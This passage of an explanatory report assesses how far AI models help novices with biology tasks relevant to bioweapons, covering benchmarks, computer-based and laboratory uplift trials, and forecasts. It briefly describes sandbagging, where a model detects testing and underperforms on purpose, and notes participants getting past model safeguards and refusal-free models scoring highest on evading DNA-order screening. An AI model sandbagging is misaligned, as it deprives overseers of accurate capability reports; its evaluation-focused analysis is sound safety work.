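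Most of the overstatement may come from what the questions leave out. The VCT presents a problem that an expert has already noticed and described, whereas a novice would have to notice the problem, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand. Only a test that people take with a model's help can show how much of the model's ability is lost in those steps. An average score can also hide a weak step that could make a whole project fail. Laurent and colleagues found that models handled some operations on DNA sequences well and others badly.

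In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains why even a good laboratory study would not automatically fill this gap. One study might show that a model answers virology questions well, and another that novices with a chatbot complete a laboratory task. Both findings can be sound without the first explaining the second. The studies may involve different models, users, conditions, outcomes or dates, so someone has to show that the result of one carries over to the other. In Reynolds's example from law, vendors cited the way they had built their research tools to advertise them as free of invented content, but a later evaluation found invented content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

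Researchers disagree about how much it matters that benchmarks largely omit physical laboratory work. Sceptics argue that laboratory skill comes from practice and that an attacker also needs expensive equipment that is hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that benchmarks barely test these obstacles, but reply that virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other difficulties and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

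### Errors that understate it

Weak elicitation is the most familiar reason benchmarks understate what a model can do. Reflection AI asked each knowledge question once per run, without tools or worked examples, but a determined user could search the web, rephrase the question and ask follow-ups. Users of an open-weight model can also train it further on specialist data.

Whether a refusal counts as an error depends on what evaluators want to measure. Refusals are part of the result when the question is what ordinary users can get from a chatbot with its safeguards on, but they hide the model's ability when the question is what someone could get after bypassing those safeguards. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a task that involved evading the screening of DNA orders. The launch version refused outright, while a version without trained refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

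A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio considers this an unsolved and increasingly relevant problem. It adds that an AI company could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the model's underlying ability kept growing. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a high score on these tests can lead to extra safeguards and delay a release.

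### Why nobody knows which errors are larger

Suppose evaluators predict uplift from a benchmark score. Leaked answers and missing physical steps make the prediction 8 percentage points too high, and weak prompting and refusals make it 6 points too low, for a net bias of +2 points. If evaluators then improve their prompting and halve the understatement, the bias grows to +5, so a better-run test gives a worse prediction. Evaluators have little basis for estimating the real sizes of these errors, because they would need to know how a change in the score affects what people achieve. The mix of errors also varies between models and can change with the next release. The score may understate uplift for a model that refuses most questions and overstate it for one trained on similar questions.

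Using many benchmarks helps only with errors that the benchmarks do not share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to recover a model's underlying abilities from its scores on many tests. Psychologists do something similar when they infer a personality trait from answers to a questionnaire, but when applied to AI, their method mostly measures the model's size, since larger models do better on nearly everything. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size or from a few summary numbers, but their methods treat every score as free of measurement error.

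Kearns combines the two. In his model, size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some random error. He tested it on results from a public leaderboard of open models. It fitted better than the psychologists' method once he allowed for complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' method. This is useful evidence that several tests measure a common ability. But all the data are benchmark scores, so if every biology test omits the physical work, a statistical model of those tests cannot reveal the omission.

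### How often developers check their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, filtered them by keyword and with an AI model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445. Of these, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about a third compared models with people.

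Some of these judgements were subjective. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also covers benchmarks of all kinds published up to 2024, so it is weak evidence about the VCT, which has an expert baseline and questions based on practical laboratory problems.

For Epoch AI's review of biological risk, Ho and Berg read model cards (the technical reports that companies publish with new models) and compared the tests in them with the arguments of people who doubt that AI makes bioweapons easier to build. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI,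 Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Ho and Berg could learn little about the tests that were not public benchmarks. In one trial, for example, Anthropic set a warning level of five times the control group's performance. The control group scored 25%, so the warning level would be 125%, and the company had not explained how the scale worked. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

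### Ruling out danger with a low score

SecureBio values benchmarks mainly because they are cheap and repeatable, but says they can also help show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If guiding a novice through a laboratory project requires certain knowledge, and a model doesn't show that knowledge even after evaluators have tried hard to draw it out, the model probably can't guide the novice. Errors that overstate danger, such as leaked answers and missing physical steps, don't weaken this argument, because a model that does badly despite them is even less worrying. The argument can fail if the benchmark understates the danger, so it depends on good elicitation.

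Inferring from a low score that a model can't help also depends on the test covering knowledge that the task requires. Expert virologists average only 22.1% on the VCT, yet they can do virology, so a score of 15% doesn't mean that a model knows too little to help. Even a model that is worse than an expert might help a novice if it is better than a web search. The inference is safest when the model does badly on easy questions as well as hard ones.

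The argument loses its force once most models pass. Imagine 100 models, of which 20 would give novices substantial uplift. On a test with a suitable pass mark, 19 of those 20 pass, along with 40 of the 80 harmless models. The chance that a model is dangerous is then 32% if it passes and about 2% if it fails, compared with 20% before the test. Now suppose models improve until 76 of the 80 harmless ones pass, while the same 20 remain dangerous. Of the 95 models that pass, 19 are dangerous, or 20%, the same proportion as among all 100 models.

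Anthropic reached a similar position with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It strengthened its safeguards without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold, saying it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. The Opus 4 model card described the VCT as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. The VCT could still rank models, but no leading model scored low enough on it to rule out dangerous capabilities.

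SecureBio expects to keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones, and says each typically lasts a few generations of models. Harder questions can again reveal differences between leading models, as when GPT-5.6 Sol scored nine points above its predecessor on World-Class Biology. They are less suited to ruling out dangerous capabilities. A novice trying to recreate a known virus may never need facts that only a handful of specialists know, so a model could fail a test of those facts and still give the novice all the help they need.

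## Evidence from trials at a computer

In some uplift trials, people work with a real AI system but hand in a written answer or plan instead of a physical result. Unlike benchmarks, these trials include the user, which removes one source of bias. If people ask poor questions or distrust good advice, they will get lower marks. Another bias remains because nobody tests whether the answers would work. A volunteer may correctly explain how to rescue a failed experiment and still ruin the next one when doing it by hand.

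### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

In February 2026, SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, published a trial with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes two designs. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, worked through 206 exam-style questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most of them did one long task, and the researchers decided at random who could use AI.

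Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. The AI group could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. The control group could search the web with AI summaries turned off.

AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so at 5% accuracy they are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%, so novices with AI were about 3.6 times as accurate (the risk ratio). The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

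The novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 5.1% for the control group and 22.2% for experts working without AI. On the human pathogen test, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for the control group and 31.0% for the experts. They beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was the molecular biology test, on which the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. But the experts had much less time per question, which may explain some of the novices' advantage.

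The exception among the eight was the 13-hour task, a virology design exercise in several parts. The control group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right literature, a step they had removed by giving every participant the key paper. If so, a model may add little for someone who already has the right document. But only about 15 people attempted the task, too few to detect a modest uplift, and the instructions left out a required section.

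The exam-style questions have a different weakness, since only ten people answered them. Suppose the benefit of AI varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average benefit across ten people has a standard error of at least 10 ÷ √10 = 3.2 points, however many questions each person answers.

Motivation could also have affected the results. Most people answering these questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. The researchers argue that this gave the control group little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist. Participants could stop after half an hour without real progress. If those without AI gave up sooner than a determined attacker would, the trial overstates uplift. Participants also alternated between working with and without AI, which could have made the trial understate uplift, because they may have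 learned some biology from the models and used it later on questions they had to answer without AI.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is the share whose written notes, as classified by an AI system, did not mention such difficulty. These counts are rough, because the same classification recorded a model refusal for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model.

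### Why models often did better alone

On most of the tests, a model working alone scored highest. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. Many participants would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers.

Part of the gap arose because the novices couldn't know in advance which model was best. On the human pathogen test, novices with AI scored 41.3%, and the average model scored 41.1%. The novices also seem to have rejected good advice. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, roughly half expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a novice who overrules it is right one time in twenty. If the novice overrules it on half the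 questions, regardless of whether it is right, the novice's accuracy will be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%, compared with the model's 50%.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. The trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, though, and a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

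The benchmark scores therefore overstate what these novices achieved with the models, while the trial probably understates what more skilled users could achieve with them. Uplift could rise without any new model as people learn when to trust the ones they have. Which score is more useful also depends on the task. The model's score alone may be the better guide when an attacker needs only a computer file, such as a working program, because they can use the output as it is. An attacker who has to carry out the work by hand must also understand the advice, so the assisted user's score is closer to what the evaluation is meant to measure.

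### Anthropic's protocol trials

Few developers had published trials of this kind by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists only one trial, by Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people, with or without access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

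Anthropic has since run trials with a more concrete outcome. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, compares that model with two earlier ones. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the published literature. The marking scheme included 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

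| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days to finish | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Six other biologists had only the internet, and the earlier Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of 11. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the group without AI. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The protocols Mythos Preview wrote alone had between three and five critical failures each, so there is no sign that the biologists improved on what the model could do by itself.

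### Whether the differences exceed the noise

The averages did not improve with every new model. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those using the older Opus 4.5, while those using Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. Whether chance could explain these gaps depends on how much results varied within each group. Anthropic doesn't report standard deviations, but its other figures limit what they could be.

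The best Opus 4.6 protocol had two critical failures, 4.6 below its group's average. Even if the other nine biologists' protocols had all had the same number of failures, the group's standard deviation would be about 1.6. If the Opus 4.5 group varied as much, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 0.7, so a gap of one failure could easily be due to chance. The Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day.

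The gap of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance. With groups of 10 and 12, the standard error of the gap is 0.43 times the standard deviation within the groups. The gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if that standard deviation is below about 2.6 failures, and a value of 2.6 is plausible for a task this difficult. Anthropic claims significance only for the comparison with the control group. A trial would need about 63 biologists per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one failure between two models, assuming a standard deviation of 2.

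The trial is more informative when Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with a fixed threshold. The company considers a result notable if the assisted group averages fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3. Its best protocol had two failures, and at most two people had fewer than four, so the standard deviation can't have been much above 2.5 and the standard error was at most about 0.7. The average is therefore well above 1.8, even with only 12 people. This trial could place one model relative to a threshold but could barely rank successive models, while the reverse is true of a benchmark with a constant bias.

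The average number of critical failures is also a poor guide to how often someone writes a protocol with none. If each of the 18 failures occurred independently and with equal probability, about 0.7% of protocols would be flawless in a group averaging 4.3 failures, and 15% in a group averaging 1.8. People who avoid one mistake probably avoid others, so flawless protocols would be more common than this calculation suggests. Twelve people are too few to measure how common they are. If one in five biologists could write a flawless protocol with the model's help, a group of twelve would still include none of them about 7% of the time.

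### Scenario trials and expert teams

Anthropic's listed evaluations for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) don't include the protocol trial, so neither model can be added to the comparison. Anthropic ran other tests of both models with human participants.

In Anthropic's scenario trials, participants write a plan for a catastrophic biological attack and outside experts judge whether it is credible. Ten biologists did this with Mythos Preview. The experts found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed, and they considered the results similar to those for earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. All the participants in these trials had the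 model, so the trials measured how far people got with it but not how much of that was due to AI.

A chemistry trial for Mythos 5 did have a control group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift. With groups this small, a standard test that compares people's ranks finds a significant difference only if the chemist with the model does better in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairs of one chemist from each group.

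Anthropic drew its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace scarce expertise from a harmless exercise about protecting crops from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

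Two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) if the teams finished in random order. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The reversal could easily be chance. Both rounds suggest that generalists with the model can produce work close to that of specialists with the model. Neither round can show that the model closed a gap between them, because no teams worked without it.

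Cost also affects which models get a human trial. In July 2026, Anthropic used only automated tests of chemical and biological risk for Claude Opus 5, because it judged that the model did not extend capabilities beyond those of Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the VCT (59% to 56%), but Anthropic ranked it lower, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours to run a protein-design project alone. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another.

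### From a written plan to a physical result

For a project that starts with a written plan, the chance of success is roughly the chance of writing a workable plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out. A trial at a computer roughly measures the first factor. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 5% to 18%, and one in ten of those people can carry it out. Success then rises from 0.5% to 1.8%. The risk ratio is 3.6 for both planning and success, but the uplift is 13 percentage points for planning and 1.3 for success.

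Even the ratio carries over only if both groups are equally good at carrying out their plans, which a written test can't measure. People who copied a plan from a model may understand it less well than people who worked it out themselves. If only 3% of them could carry it out, their success rate would be 0.54%, and nearly all the uplift would disappear. But a model that also helps with problems in the laboratory might double their chance of carrying out the plan to 20%, which would raise their success rate to 3.6%.

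People who plan an experiment with AI may struggle to carry it out in a laboratory. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, participants with AI who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45% accuracy. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. It had also warned that even if a biologist wrote a perfect protocol in its trial, a large gap would remain between writing the protocol and executing it. But someone who works from a flawed plan can notice that a step has failed, ask the model why and try again. Participants who hand in a single written protocol can't, so a trial in which every protocol contains a critical failure doesn't prove that those people would fail in a laboratory.

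## Evidence from trials in a physical laboratory

In a laboratory trial, volunteers carry out their plans, and examiners judge the cells or DNA they produce instead of a written answer. Few groups have run such a trial, and by far the largest comes from Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between novices with and without AI in how many finished a demanding sequence of tasks.

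### How Active Site ran its trial

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a control group with only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

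The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including two released during the trial. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the control group's devices. Four members of that group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

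The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Two coordinators who took no part in the judging collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the two groups' samples. The researchers registered their design in advance and fixed their analysis before they learned who had been in which group. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, while they were still blinded. The main analysis counts the 25 people who left early or missed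 too many sessions as failures.

### What the novices achieved

Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Without AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
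| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The test was one-sided, checking only for a benefit, so it could not have shown that AI made people perform worse.

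The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the AI group did better (P = 0.059) and succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). This difference is statistically significant, but it deserves little weight on its own because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if AI had no effect, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time.

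Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of molecular cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few extra people who make a good start can therefore put their group ahead at several steps in a row. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

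Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and adjusted for task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it gives reason to expect modest uplift but does not demonstrate it.

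### Why nine successes settle so little

When planning the trial, the researchers expected many more people to finish. They assumed that people without AI would succeed at the three core tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time, which multiplies to a 13% chance of completing all three. They also assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. For people with AI, they assumed 40.4%. At rates like these, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of a significant result.

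The control group's actual success rate was 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed roughly 315 people per group, four times as many as they had. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean a rise to 17.4%.

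The difference between the groups is 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points. The approximation is poor with only nine successes. It assumes that chance errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, and it treats the observed rates as if they were the true ones. If nobody in a group had succeeded, the formula would give that group no variance at all. The interval in the table, −9.9 to 6.9, comes from a method better suited to small counts.

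Low success rates made the trial's estimate of the difference in percentage points more precise than its designers expected, but left the risk ratio imprecise. At the rates assumed in the plan, the standard error of the difference would have been 7.2 points. The estimated risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% against 6.6%.

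The successes also seem to have come from a few unusually able people. In the control group, 18% succeeded at molecular cloning and 12% at virus production. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two people in the group would have managed both, but five completed the whole core sequence. In cell culture, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of success, while having AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The main result therefore depends heavily on how many very able people were assigned by chance to each group.

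### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* as 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups are small, so their ranking is uncertain.

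A trial with only nine successes is enough to reject the overall forecast. If 27% of novices could complete the sequence with AI, a group of 77 would contain about 21 successes on average, and the chance of four or fewer would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would be about 0.4%. The control group's result is more consistent with its forecast. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed about 9% of the time.

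Some of this error is about how hard the tasks were, which is separate from uplift. The two medians imply an uplift of about 15 percentage points. If both had been right, the standard error of the difference would have been 6.3 points, and about 0.5% of trials would produce a result as low as −1.4. If AI had instead raised success by 4 points, from 6.6% to 10.6%, about 12% of trials would produce a result that low. The trial is therefore strong evidence against an uplift of 15 points but weak evidence against one of 4.

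The same comparison can be made with squared error. If the true uplift was 6.9 points, the top of the trial's interval, the forecast was 8.1 points too high. Its squared error would be 66, while the trial's variance is about 14. A forecast of 5 points would have been 1.9 points off, for a squared error of about 4, and the trial would not have improved on it on average.

Benchmarks were a large part of the available evidence, though the forecasters did not use a fixed rule to derive their numbers from benchmark scores. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes that the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone.

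The respondents' estimates of danger changed less than their estimates of laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. Their median estimate given that fivefold uplift was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. For a real repeat with 2026 models, they expected 7% of the AI group to finish.

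### Why the gain at a computer was larger

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices using models from the same period were about 3.6 times as accurate at answering questions as people without AI. Its confidence interval corresponds to risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task.

Part of the contrast arises because the trials defined success differently. More than half the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. In percentage points, the gain was similar for cell culture (13.6) and the computer tasks (about 12). But the odds ratio, which has no such ceiling, was still lower for cell culture, at 1.8 compared with 4.16. AI also did not triple the success rate on the harder laboratory tasks, where the control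 group's success rate was low enough to allow it.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that novices needed to see techniques demonstrated. But cell culture supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, and 55% of the control group managed it without a teacher.

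In molecular cloning, much of the trouble began before the practical work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, found that only 29 of the 77 participants had a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. The original analysis had recorded 56 as requesting the right materials. Since only 12 went on to succeed, a lack of manual skill had looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

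In the AI group, 38% had a workable plan and 41% of those people carried it out, which gives the 16% success rate in the table. Choosing the materials is done at a computer, where a language model should be most useful, but the models often gave wrong advice. The 41% may overstate the novices' manual skill, since people who planned well were probably more capable in general. The breakdown also covers only people who had AI, so it does not show how their planning compared with the control group's. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They suggest that trials with more advanced models could find more uplift.

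Bad advice does more harm to people who can't recognise it. Hong and colleagues note that a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the AI group made their first request for materials sooner than the control group but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Their opinion of AI also fell over the eight weeks, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Novices in the computer trial often failed to recognise good advice too, and overruled it.

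Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group apparently never uploaded an image, although a model might have diagnosed a problem from a photograph. This count excludes Claude, whose data the researchers couldn't export. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). If poor use were the main problem, heavier users should have done better, but neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture. This evidence is not conclusive, because the estimates are imprecise and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

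If wrong advice was the main obstacle, a benchmark that tests the same planning step could track improvement as models get better, but if the obstacle was manual skill, scores could keep rising with little effect in the laboratory. The cloning notebooks support the wrong-advice explanation for one task, but nobody has published a similar breakdown for the others. Experienced scientists may face some of the same limits. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

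### The Los Alamos pilot

The few earlier trials with hands-on laboratory work were small, short or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes one of them, a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

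| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If AI had no effect, chance alone would still give the AI group a first-attempt lead at least this large about 26% of the time. With five people per group, a difference would be significant on a one-sided test like Active Site's only if at least four more people succeeded with AI than without it. Experts also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The paper calls its results "consistent with" uplift and warns that the study was too small for statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary goes further, presenting the findings as showing ways AI can uplift novices.

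The observations are more useful than the counts. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The Los Alamos team recommends choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a task most people can do unaided leaves little room for uplift. But such a hard task is useful only if AI makes people much more likely to finish it. The core sequence in Active Site's trial was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished, and the trial lost most of its statistical power. The Los Alamos team also suggests dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that every participant provides data on every segment. In Active Site's trial,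 people who could not keep their cells alive never got to attempt virus production.

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. People with some training can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so they may get dangerous help from models years before a trial detects uplift among novices. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science.

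The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing if they had the means. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. Experts would pose the greater threat only if each attacker were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice, which is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero. The comparison also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack.

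Righetti accepts in his post for METR that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. He thinks trials with expert teams are essential and that researchers should start piloting them now, but he expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ widely in skill, which adds variance. Testing each expert both with and without AI, as the computer trial did with ten of its novices, would remove much of that variance.

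A second objection is that the trial understates what a determined attacker could do. Participants worked four hours a day, could not study the tasks at home, and could not ask for help by email or in online forums. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, which is a weak substitute for an attacker's motivation. They also had only eight weeks to learn to use the models, and they had no specialised software built around the models.

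Hong and colleagues agree that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. However, other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, the cloning task was simpler than real ones, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Righetti says it is not yet clear whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

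Most of these conditions applied to both groups, so they bias the estimate of uplift only if they change how much AI adds. A ban on asking for help may exaggerate the estimate, because a chatbot is more useful to someone who has nobody else to ask. The lack of time to master the models probably lowers the estimate. A longer trial with better-trained users could test this, but participants would also have more time to learn the laboratory work without AI.

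## When the thing being measured changes

The trade-off between bias and variance assumes a single, fixed target. In the invented example, the trial and the benchmark-based prediction are both meant to estimate a true uplift of 10 percentage points, which stays the same while evaluators recruit volunteers, analyse results and decide what to do. If the uplift rose to 16 during that time, a trial that had measured 10 exactly would be 6 points off, and a larger trial would not reduce that error. Drift is a change over time in either the target or a proxy's bias.

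### What moves

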